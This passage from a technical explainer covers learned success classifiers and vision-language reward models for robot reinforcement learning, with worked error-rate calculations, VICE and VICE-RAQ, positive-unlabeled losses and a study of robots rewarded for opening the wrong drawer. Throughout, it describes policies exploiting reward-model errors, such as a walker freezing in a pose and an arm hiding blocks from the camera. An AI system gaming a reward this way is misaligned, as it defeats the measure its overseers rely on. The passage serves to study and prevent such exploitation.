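The stricter rule removed six of the eight false positives but also missed five of the fifteen successes that the looser rule had recognised. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either rule. With only 18 failures in the sample, the stricter rule's true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

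Missed successes mattered little for Guo and colleagues, because the video model could always produce more attempts. Average success on the five tasks rose from 46% to 86.8% after two rounds, compared with 75.2% for a policy that learned only from successful real attempts. This is evidence that a filter that misses half of the successes can still be useful, but not that the same cut-off would work as a reward during trial and error on a real arm, where each success takes time to produce.

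We can use the error rates from the 40 attempts to roughly estimate the downside. Suppose that 1 attempt in 20 succeeds early in training, a far smaller share than in the hand-labelled sample, and that the model's two error rates stay the same.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Direct yes or no | Probability of "yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded successes | 34 | 23 |
| Rewarded failures | 422 | 106 |
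| Attempts per rewarded success | 29 | 44 |
| Rewarded failures per rewarded success | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The stricter rule makes the robot wait 50% longer for each deserved reward but cuts false rewards to a quarter. More than four in five of the remaining rewards would still go to failures. A classifier for one peg should do much better than a general model that judges scoops and circles, but the same kind of trade-off applies, and an engineer can estimate it the same way from a few dozen hand-checked attempts.

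If the predictions are calibrated, the cut-off follows from how harmful the two errors are. Suppose that rewarding a failure does k times as much damage as rewarding a success does good. Paying the reward is then worthwhile when p > k(1 − p), which means

p > k/(k + 1)

A cut-off of 0.8 corresponds to k = 4, and the peg's cut-off of 0.85 corresponds to k of about 5.7. These values hold only if the model is calibrated. If observations with a predicted score of 0.9 are really approved only 70% of the time, a cut-off of 0.85 still accepts them, although they should pass only if k is below 2.33. The engineer therefore has to choose the cut-off using scored test attempts with the same model, and choose it again whenever the model is refitted or the range of its predictions changes.

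## How a policy finds observations that fool the model

An engineer who picks a cut-off from scored test attempts relies on error rates that hold only for similar attempts. As the policy trains, its attempts change, and the model has to score observations less and less like the ones the instructor saw.

### The training loop

Singh and colleagues train their robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that updates both the policy and a critic, which is the network that estimates returns. The algorithm repeats four steps.

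1. Act. The policy chooses an action from the current observation, partly at random, so that the robot tries variations.
2. Store. The computer adds the observation, the action and the next observation to a replay buffer, a growing record of what the robot has done.
3. Score. The algorithm draws a batch from the buffer, and the reward model scores every observation in it.
4. Update. The critic moves its estimate for each action towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

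In the fourth step, a reward also raises the value of the moves that lead up to it. Suppose the model gives a reward of 1 to a peg standing behind the hole, and the program ends the episode there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic can learn to value an observation 20 steps earlier at about 0.82, so the policy starts steering towards the back of the hole from some distance away.

None of the four steps involves the instructor. For the bookshelf task, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 images of success at the start, and their robot then took 19,000 steps in about three hours. Early in training, random actions lead to clumsy positions that nobody thought to record. Later, each update makes observations with high predicted scores more common, including both real successes and the model's false positives.

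### False rewards at a low success rate

False positives cause trouble even before the policy has learned to seek them out. Take a classifier that recognises 95% of successes and wrongly approves 2% of failures, and let it score each attempt once, at the end. If the policy succeeds once in 100 attempts, those attempts bring 0.95 deserved rewards and 1.98 false ones on average, or about two rewarded failures for each rewarded success. For a success rate s, a share c of successes recognised and a share f of failures approved, the ratio is

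false rewards / deserved rewards = f(1 − s)/(cs)

| Success rate of the policy | False rewards per deserved reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 |
| 1% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

False rewards outnumber deserved ones until the success rate passes f/(c + f), which is 2.1% here. If demonstrations bring a policy to 30% success before trial and error begins, it gets about 20 deserved rewards for each false one. Demonstrations therefore save time and reduce the effect of false positives.

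False successes are more common when the program checks every frame and ends the episode at the first approval. With an error rate of 0.5% per frame and 200 frames, a failed attempt has a 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37 chance of avoiding a false success, so 63% of failed attempts earn a reward. At one success per 100 attempts, there are about 63 rewarded failures for each success. Limiting false successes to 5% of failed attempts would require an error rate of about 1 in 3,900 frames.

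This calculation assumes independent errors. If they came in blocks of ten frames instead, the 200 frames would amount to 20 independent chances, and 9.5% of failed attempts would earn a reward. Requiring two approvals in a row would help a great deal against independent errors but hardly at all against errors that come in blocks. Scoring less often is more reliable. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, query their model once per episode, mainly to save computation, which also leaves only one chance per attempt for a false success.

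### From an occasional error to a habit

A policy can exploit a classifier's error only if it can trigger that error repeatedly. Suppose the classifier stays fixed during training, and the 2% of failures it approves all show the peg standing behind the hole. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of every rewarded kind of ending relative to the unrewarded ones. Real learning algorithms don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows the direction of the change.

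| Rounds of training | Attempts the model approves | True successes | Share of failures approved | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 16.0% | 39.5% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 31.4% | 95.4% | 34.5% |

The true success rate rises thirtyfold, so a team watching only that number would think training was going well. Meanwhile, the classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 35%, because the policy has made the classifier's once-rare mistake common. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues also measured successes and wrong-object failures rising together.

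In other cases, true success never rises. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a general vision-language model as the success detector. In all five training runs, the predicted reward went up, but the arm never completed the task. The detector tended to report success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

Some of these exploits are easy to recognise in the recordings. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes a simulated walker that struck a walking pose and stood still, and an arm that kept earning reward after it dropped an object because its gripper was outside the camera's view. Another arm, meant to stack blocks, hid all the objects from the camera. The reward models had learned from the simulator's true rewards, on recordings from every stage of an earlier policy's training, so neither careless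 scoring nor a lack of failures in the data explains the errors.

Xu and Denil also tried an ensemble, in which they fitted several models to the same data and used the lowest prediction as the reward. On the walking task, this worked better than a single model at first, but the policy later got worse. The models had all learned from the same observations, and none was reliable on the new ones.

A fixed classifier can work. In SERL, Luo and colleagues used one for routing a cable into a clip and for moving an object between two bins, and the policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Training took 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the two relocation policies together. Each task started from 20 demonstrations, which supplied half of every training batch. Singh and colleagues' fixed classifiers failed on all three real tasks, where the policy had no demonstrations to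 keep it near familiar observations. That is a plausible reason for the difference, although the tasks and algorithms also differed.

### VICE: the policy's own observations as bad examples

Singh and colleagues point out that a fixed classifier is safe only if its bad examples cover every observation the robot might reach. No instructor can record all of these observations in advance, but the policy produces the relevant ones during training. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that uses them.

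1. The user supplies examples of success.
2. The current policy runs, and the computer saves what the robot observes.
3. The classifier trains to tell the success examples (label 1) from the policy's observations (label 0).
4. The policy trains on a reward from the updated classifier, and the process returns to step 2.

If the policy starts putting the peg behind the hole, pictures of that position become bad examples in the next round and their predicted score falls, even if the instructor hasn't noticed the problem. But when the policy starts inserting the peg correctly, pictures of the correct insertion become bad examples too.

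The effect on the predicted score follows from the cross-entropy loss. Let q_E be how common an observation is among the success examples, and let q_π be how common it is among the policy's observations. With equally many of each in a batch, this observation contributes −q_E ln D − q_π ln(1 − D) to the loss, where D is the classifier's output. Setting the slope to zero gives q_E/D = q_π/(1 − D), so the best output is

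D = q_E/(q_E + q_π)

When the policy's observations match the success examples, q_E equals q_π and D is 0.5. To see how D reaches this value, we can treat all pictures of an inserted peg as one kind of observation that makes up the whole set of examples.

| Share of the policy's observations that show an inserted peg | Best output D for an inserted peg |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
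| 100% | 0.50 |

D is therefore no longer the probability that the instructor would approve. With a cut-off of 0.85, a correct insertion would earn no reward once inserted pegs made up more than 18% of the policy's observations. If the reward varies with D instead, success can still be the best option, because D should be 0 for observations that never appear among the examples. So a reward from VICE should not depend on a fixed cut-off.

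Fu and colleagues also separate the reward from the policy's habits by giving the classifier a special form:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here f is the learned part, and π(a|s) is the policy's probability density for action a in situation s. When D reaches 0.5, f equals ln π(a|s), which can still differ between actions and situations. Singh and colleagues use f itself as the reward, and in theory it settles at the logarithm of the probability of success.

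Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. The fixed classifier's bad examples came from a policy that acted at random. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials (lower is better), with the spread in brackets.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
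| Walk a four-legged robot to a spot 3 m away | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Push a cylinder with an arm | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended up almost as far from the goal as it had started. On the walking and pushing tasks, VICE did better than training on the true reward, probably because its reward increased gradually on the way to the goal, while the true reward was 0 everywhere outside it. The comparison with the fixed classifier somewhat favors VICE, because a random policy seldom gets near success and so gave the classifier few near misses to learn from. An instructor who scored near misses could have trained a better classifier.

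The figures in the table come from a version that asks for success at every step. Fu and colleagues also tried asking for success at least once, which seems closer to what an instructor wants from the peg task. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which brings back the per-frame problem. A peg that hovers for five steps at p = 0.6 would get 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99, because the formula treats each step as an independent chance of success even though all five show the same failure. The average distances for VICE were nearly the same in both versions, but these tasks did not test hovering.

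VICE also needs many success examples, because it learns what success looks like only from them. The original version requires an action with each example, but a photograph of a finished task doesn't include one. Singh and colleagues removed this requirement by sampling the missing action from the current policy, and they took the bad examples from the whole replay buffer to save robot time. With 80 images per task on the real arm, this version of VICE achieved 100% success at draping a cloth, 60% at shelving a book and 0% at pushing a mug onto a coaster.

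### VICE-RAQ: questions about the highest predictions

Singh and colleagues' full method, VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), also asks the user questions. At fixed intervals, the program picks the observation with the highest predicted success since the last question and asks the user whether it shows success.

A common alternative is to ask the user about the observation with the most uncertain prediction, the one closest to p = 0.5. The team tried this and got poor results. They explain that the model has to avoid false positives where the policy tends to go, but doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, and only an observation with a high predicted score can be a harmful false positive. Failures are also easy to collect, so asking about a probable failure wastes the user's time.

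In RAQ alone, the user's yes and no answers both go into the training data. In VICE-RAQ, a yes adds the observation to the success examples, while a no changes nothing because the observation already counts as a bad example. VICE thus suppresses false positives, and the user's answers supply varied successes that the original examples lacked. A comparison of the methods on the real arm, with ten test trials per entry, shows what each part contributes.

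| Task | Robot steps | Questions | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 19,000 | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user answered questions about fewer than 1 in 200 observations. On the shelf task, RAQ on its own failed completely despite 75 answers, perhaps because the robot could reach more kinds of misleading position than 75 answers could rule out. On the coaster task, VICE failed on its own but succeeded with the user's answers. In simulation, the team trained each method five times from ten success images. VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success at opening a door in every run, while RAQ and VICE each succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single real-robot result for either could be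 partly due to luck.

Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and mixes their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets a label of 0.7. This counters saturation, and they found it made the reward easier to learn from. The success rates therefore don't come from the choice of questions alone.

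Asking about the highest prediction can reinforce the model's mistake if the instructor makes it too. If the instructor approves 70% of the pictures with the peg behind the hole, ten questions about such pictures would add seven false success examples. In RAQ alone, these would teach the model to reward the failure. VICE limits the harm. With 80 correct examples, the seven false ones make up 8% of the set, and once the policy spends half its time behind the hole, the best D for that position is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.5) = 0.14. But the policy has to learn to put the peg behind the hole before the score falls, and further wrong answers would raise the score again. Showing the instructor a second camera view with each question would be a better safeguard.

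### Treating the policy's observations as unlabelled

VICE's false labels do more harm as the policy improves. Once most of the policy's final observations show success, the classifier can lower its loss only by finding differences unrelated to the task, such as the lighting on the day the user took the example pictures. Xu and Denil saw this happen in GAIL, where the discriminator also treats everything the policy does as bad. The discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it was trained on, but it accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations.

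Their remedy is positive-unlabeled learning, which fits a classifier to known good examples and a mixture of good and bad ones. The policy's observations are the mixture. Let η be the share of them that show success, and define three averages:

- A is the average of −ln p over the success examples.
- B is the average of −ln(1 − p) over the same success examples.
- C is the average of −ln(1 − p) over the policy's observations.

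If someone had labelled the policy's failures, the ordinary loss would be ηA + (1 − η)N, where N is the average of −ln(1 − p) over those failures. Nobody has, but C is itself a mixture. If the policy's successes look like the success examples, then C = ηB + (1 − η)N, and so (1 − η)N = C − ηB. Substituting this gives a loss that needs no known failures:

L = ηA + max(−β, C − ηB)

The true value of (1 − η)N can't be negative, but a flexible neural network can push the estimate C − ηB below zero by memorising the examples. The maximum stops the network from lowering the loss this way, apart from a small tolerance β for random variation between batches.

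Suppose 30% of the policy's observations show success, and the model predicts 0.9 for every success and 0.1 for every failure. Then B = 2.303 and C = 0.3 × 2.303 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.765. Almost all of C comes from the policy's real successes, and VICE would push the model to score those lower. This loss instead subtracts ηB = 0.691, which leaves 0.074, the failures' contribution.

The method depends on η, which is unknown and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil keep it fixed and choose it by trial. On a simulated lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the classifier reject nearly everything, and higher values made it accept nearly everything. The loss explains why the classifier can accept too much. With η at 0.5, B at 2.303 and β at 0, C can grow to 1.15 before the loss starts to rise, so the model can give 0.9 to about 48% of the policy's observations without raising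 the loss. If only 5% of the observations really show success, failures that score 0.9 can make up another 43%. A value of η that suits a competent policy can therefore let the model reward many failures while the policy is still poor.

Xu and Denil tested the loss in two ways, each with five training runs on simulated walking, lifting and stacking. When it replaced the discriminator's loss in GAIL, the walking results barely changed, because every version did well. On lifting, the policy learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, it beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance. The new discriminator accepted all the held-out demonstrations throughout training and still rejected the known failures.

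They also used the loss to build a filter for an existing reward model. A second classifier treats the scored observations as good examples and the policy's observations as the mixture, and the program gives the predicted reward only when this classifier's output exceeds 0.5. The filter cut off the reward as soon as the arm's gripper left the camera's view, and the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. A filter like this could be added to a thumbs-up model without new scores, but it may withhold reward from a correct insertion that looks unfamiliar. The experiments also used simulated rewards rather than a person's judgements.

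*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied positive-unlabeled learning to fixed recordings of a simulated arm. Each task had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful, and 161 to 298 of the successful ones served as demonstrations. The positive-unlabeled loss raised the return from 173 to 214 in a sliding task and from 232 to 257 in a stacking task. Giving a reward of 1 to the demonstrations and 0 to everything else gave returns of 58 and 208, and the true reward gave 312 and 300. Fixed recordings suit the method because η doesn't change, but they provide little evidence about exploitation, since the policy never produces new observations that the model could score wrongly.

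An instructor who gives thumbs-downs supplies some known failures, which are worth using. Xu and Denil derive a loss that combines known successes, known failures and unlabelled observations, but leave testing it to future work. In theory, this version looks the most suitable for the peg, since the known failures could include the positions behind the hole that resemble success.

### Choosing the questions in theory

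In Kong and Yang's method, by contrast, the robot first explores without any reward and records where it can go. The algorithm then picks a set of recorded situations and actions, and the person marks each as good or bad. The algorithm computes a policy only after the person has finished marking them.

To choose a question, the algorithm considers all the reward models that nearly agree on the questions chosen so far. For each recorded situation and action z, it finds the two models f and f′ that disagree most:

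b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|

The algorithm then adds the z with the largest b(z) to the list. This differs from choosing pictures whose predictions are near 0.5. If an instructor approves a borderline picture half the time, its prediction will stay near 0.5 however often the instructor labels it. But the disagreement between models shrinks as labels accumulate, so the algorithm moves on to other pictures. It also doesn't need a label before choosing the next picture, so the instructor can label the whole list in one sitting.

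Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows as

H · d²/Δ²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, d measures how complex the possible reward models are, and Δ is the margin from one half that their proof requires. If the instructor's margin drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the bound grows ninefold. In a small simulation, the algorithm needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it did not choose its questions actively. With the number of questions fixed, the average error was 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

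The guarantee covers exploitation because the reward has to be right wherever any policy might go. This requirement also makes the method hard to use on a real arm, since the exploration has to reach the back of the hole before anyone knows that the position matters. The simulation had a limited number of separate situations and a simple linear reward. For a neural network that reads camera images, d may be too large for the bound to be useful. Singh and colleagues' rule has no comparable guarantee, but it uses its few questions on the places where the current policy is heading. A team could use both methods, asking about a varied list before training and about the highest predictions during it.

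### Fixed and refitted models in 2026

Robot teams still disagree on whether to change the reward model once training has started. Gumbsch and colleagues keep it fixed and improve it beforehand. Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the vision-language model's parameters alone and rewrites the instruction it receives. A person supplies between 3 and 20 demonstrations and marks when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments, so a demonstration of 100 steps yields 100 clips, most of them unfinished attempts. A second model sees examples of the detector's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps it if it raises

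(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognised)

The small weight gives priority to removing false positives, but it can also make a useless instruction outscore a good one. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, and one that makes the detector reject everything scores 1.00. An instruction that lets the detector recognise every success but approve 2% of failures scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the search rarely recovers once it settles on rejecting everything, so they run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

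The tuned detector led to better policies than the other ready-made detectors in simulation, and a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot with no hand-written reward. The method mainly corrects premature approvals, because the demonstrations contain many unfinished moments. The demonstrations don't show the strange positions that a policy discovers later, and a fixed instruction can't be adjusted for them. HIL-SERL's extra recordings of the classifier's errors also miss these positions if the team makes the recordings only before training.

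Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, refit the reward model during training. Their model, eVTA₀, covers many tasks and estimates the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed. It learns from one success or failure label per attempt, which makes it closer to thumbs-up scoring than most general models are. For the last observation of an attempt, the training target is the outcome, 1 or 0. For earlier observations, the target is the prediction that a slowly changing copy of the model makes after receiving the next observation. If a peg on the rim leads half the time to a position with an estimate of 0.9 and otherwise to one with an estimate of 0.1, the estimate for the rim settles at 0.5. One label per attempt thus produces a graded reward for every step, equal to p − 1, where p is the estimated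 probability of success.

The closed-loop method RLER regularly updates the reward model with the policy's new attempts, then trains the policy on the updated rewards. On real robots, this raised overall success by 20% to 26% over the initial policies. Under conditions unlike those in the training data, the gain was 35% to 36% over the initial policies and 15% to 20% over policies trained with the same reward model kept fixed.

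The comparison with the fixed model is direct evidence for refitting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exploitation. The chance of eventual success also depends on the policy's skill. A peg on the rim may lead to success 10% of the time for an unskilled policy and 90% for a skilled one, so a fixed estimate goes out of date even if the policy never exploits it. Whether the peg is in the hole now doesn't depend on skill, so a classifier that detects this may gain less from refitting. RLER also needs a correct label for every new attempt it learns from, because a false success label would distort the targets for all earlier steps in that attempt.

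Refitting also creates practical problems. If a program stores each reward when the robot acts, it keeps training on the old model's false rewards after the model has changed. Singh and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the reward each time the algorithm draws an observation from the buffer, so correcting one false positive changes the reward for every similar past attempt. The critic still needs time to unlearn its old estimates. A rising average reward is also no longer a sign of progress, because the reward model is changing along with the policy.

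With either kind of model, the instructor can review a random sample of the attempts that the model approved. If 30% of the approvals are false, a sample of 20 has a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least one false positive. If 5% are false, the chance is 64%. The sample has to come from the current policy, because finding no false positives in last week's attempts doesn't rule out a behavior the robot has learned since then.

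## Why accurate reward models can still reward the wrong behaviour

The walker that froze in a walking pose and the arm that hid its blocks earned reward through strange observations. A policy can also earn false rewards by doing something ordinary well. If a robot is told to open the middle drawer and smoothly opens the upper one, the recording looks a lot like a success. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo and colleagues investigated why training on a learned reward can make both successes and such failures more common.

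### The wrong drawer

The simulated robot faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An episode counts as a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it doesn't, and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the episode counts as a wrong-object failure. All other episodes are "other failures", and in most of these the robot achieves very little. These labels come from the drawer positions in the simulator, so they don't depend on any reward model.

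The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The team then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 episodes each. After each episode, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success became the reward. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened, as a fraction of 54 mm.

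| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both rates. The small rise under the true reward is within the margin of error. Robometer training produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. Three more runs per reward on a second machine gave a similar result. All runs used the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the difference must come from the reward.

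The developers' recipe penalises the robot for every step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that cut-off, but only 73% of successes did. The wrong-object failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Because the reward penalises every step, the robot would therefore get more reward for opening the wrong drawer than the right one.

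Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on both reward models. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training with a true reward raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. Every policy faced the same 512 test starts, so the team could compare outcomes from each start. Across five Robometer runs, 302 episodes that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The new wrong-object failures mostly replaced other failures, so they didn't lower the success rate.

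The team also ran policies from the first experiment on a real Franka arm without further training. The arm stood in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
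| Trained on the true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After Robometer training, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The gap between 24.2% and 10.0% has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so we can be fairly confident of its direction but not its size. Each of the three Robometer policies had at least 9 wrong-object failures in 40 trials, while no control policy had more than 5.

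### How a good accuracy figure hides the problem

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Robometer's AUROC was fairly high, at 0.850, on the starting policy's 512 episodes. It fell to 0.539, barely better than chance, when Luo and colleagues compared the successes with only the wrong-object failures.

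The two figures fit together because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. The 512 episodes contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Wrong-object failures therefore made up 72/424, or 17%, of all failures. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, so the overall figure is

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.092 + 0.759 ≈ 0.85

The easy comparisons contribute almost all of the overall AUROC. Even if every wrong-object failure had earned more than every success, the first term would have dropped to 0, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The second drawer layout came closer to this extreme. Over 20,992 episodes from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but a wrong-object failure earned more than a success 63% of the time. In 13 of the 16 episodes with the highest rewards, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

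To find out why, the team gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the mean reward for the successful drawer episodes fell from 0.68 to 0.01. But with "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for those in which it opened the top one. Robometer's rewards distinguish a drawer task from a cup task but don't reliably reflect which drawer the instruction means. RoboReward-8B also graded the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, averaging 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

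### The growth rule

At the start of the first experiment, the reward model still gave successes a slightly higher mean reward than wrong-object failures (0.64 versus 0.61). A short derivation shows why both can become more common during training, instead of successes increasing at the expense of wrong-object failures.

Many algorithms limit how far a policy moves away from its starting point. In an idealised form, training picks the policy π that maximises

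E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r] is the expected reward of an episode and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how much the policy π differs from π₀. It is the sum of π(τ) ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over all episodes τ, where π(τ) and π₀(τ) are the probabilities of τ under each policy. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised, so a large 1/β means strong optimisation.

At the maximum, no shift of probability from one episode to another can improve the total. Setting the derivatives to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

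r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) = constant

and therefore

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

Training thus multiplies each episode's old probability by a factor that rises with its reward, then rescales everything to add up to 1. For a class of episodes c, such as the wrong-object failures, the new share is the old share times the average factor in the class, divided by the average factor overall. When 1/β is small, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the result simplifies to

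new share ≈ old share × [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

where r̄_c is the mean reward in the class and r̄ is the mean over all episodes. A class grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't matter whether some other class earns even more.

In the drawer experiment the overall mean was 0.32. With 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Both of the higher-paid classes were far above 0.32, so both should grow. The exact formula gives these shares:

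| Strength 1/β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 27.2% | 36.5% |
| 9 | 59.2% | 37.0% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

Wrong-object failures keep becoming more common until the overall mean passes their own 0.61, which happens only after the other failures have almost disappeared. Even at a strength of 50, wrong-object failures are slightly more common than before training.

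The table uses the class's mean reward for every episode in a class, but real rewards vary within a class. This variation matters most under strong optimisation, because the exponential factor then favours the few episodes with the highest rewards. If those episodes are wrong-object failures, the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues observed this in a restricted set-up, where the policy's network stayed fixed and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steered it. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

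The team's own prediction for the drawer used each episode's actual reward and set β so that the mean reward rose as much as it had in training. The predicted increases were 9.7 points for successes and 7.2 for wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over the eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because it only changes how common existing behaviours are, whereas real training also produces new ones.

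### Which episodes compete

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode. In the team's other task, stacking, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the right cube, so the relevant comparison is between those two outcomes.

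Before training, Robometer gave these mean rewards to stacks in scenes with the near-red decoy:

| Where the cube came from | Right cube | Near-red decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Second position | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The stacked cube's position changed the reward by 0.15 to 0.18, while the choice of cube changed it by only 0.03 to 0.06. With the right cube in the first position and the decoy in the second, the reward was 0.67 for stacking the decoy and 0.55 for stacking the right cube. With the cubes swapped, it was 0.52 for the decoy and 0.73 for the right cube. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before any training, that the robot would come to stack the wrong cube more often only in the first arrangement. The rate of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to 0% in the swapped one.

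In a third arrangement, the correct cube was again in the first position, but the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy below 0.2. Because the policy chose cubes by position regardless of the decoy's colour, the low rewards for blue also steered it away from the near-red decoy. It stopped stacking decoys of either colour, as the team had predicted.

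Applying the rule correctly takes some knowledge of the policy. After the swap, decoy stacks still earned 0.52, above the average of 0.34 across all episodes. Anyone who used the overall average, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase.

### A check before training

Since the rule needs only the starting policy's episodes, a team can apply it before training.

1. Run the starting policy once on the set of starting positions reserved for testing.
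2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Compute the reward model's reward for each episode.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean of the episodes they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

In all nine of the team's studies with full training, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would end up more common than under a true reward. It gave a warning in the five studies where they did and none in the other four. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. The studies cover only two tasks from one team, and eight of them used some form of Robometer, so the record is less varied than it looks.

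The labelling is manageable because the team's checks used only 120 to 512 episodes. At ten seconds per video, a person could label that many in 20 minutes to about an hour and a half, compared with 14 hours for all 5,040 episodes of a single training run. On the real arm, 10 of the starting policy's 120 trials were wrong-object failures. Robometer gave those ten a mean reward of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so ten examples were enough for a clear warning.

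The check could miss a rarer failure. One that occurs in 1% of episodes has a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 episodes. The check also can't detect behaviour that first appears during training, or a kind of failure that nobody thought to label separately. Repeating it periodically on the current policy would help with new behaviour, but would take another 20 minutes of labelling each time.

Even with a warning, the problem is hard to fix. Training more gently only slows the growth in wrong-object failures. In the second drawer layout, they were up by 0.7 points after 10 rounds and 3.8 after 40. Subtracting the reward for "open the top drawer" from the reward for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking much worse, because naming the top drawer raises Robometer's reward for opening the middle one.

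### Re-rendering the scene

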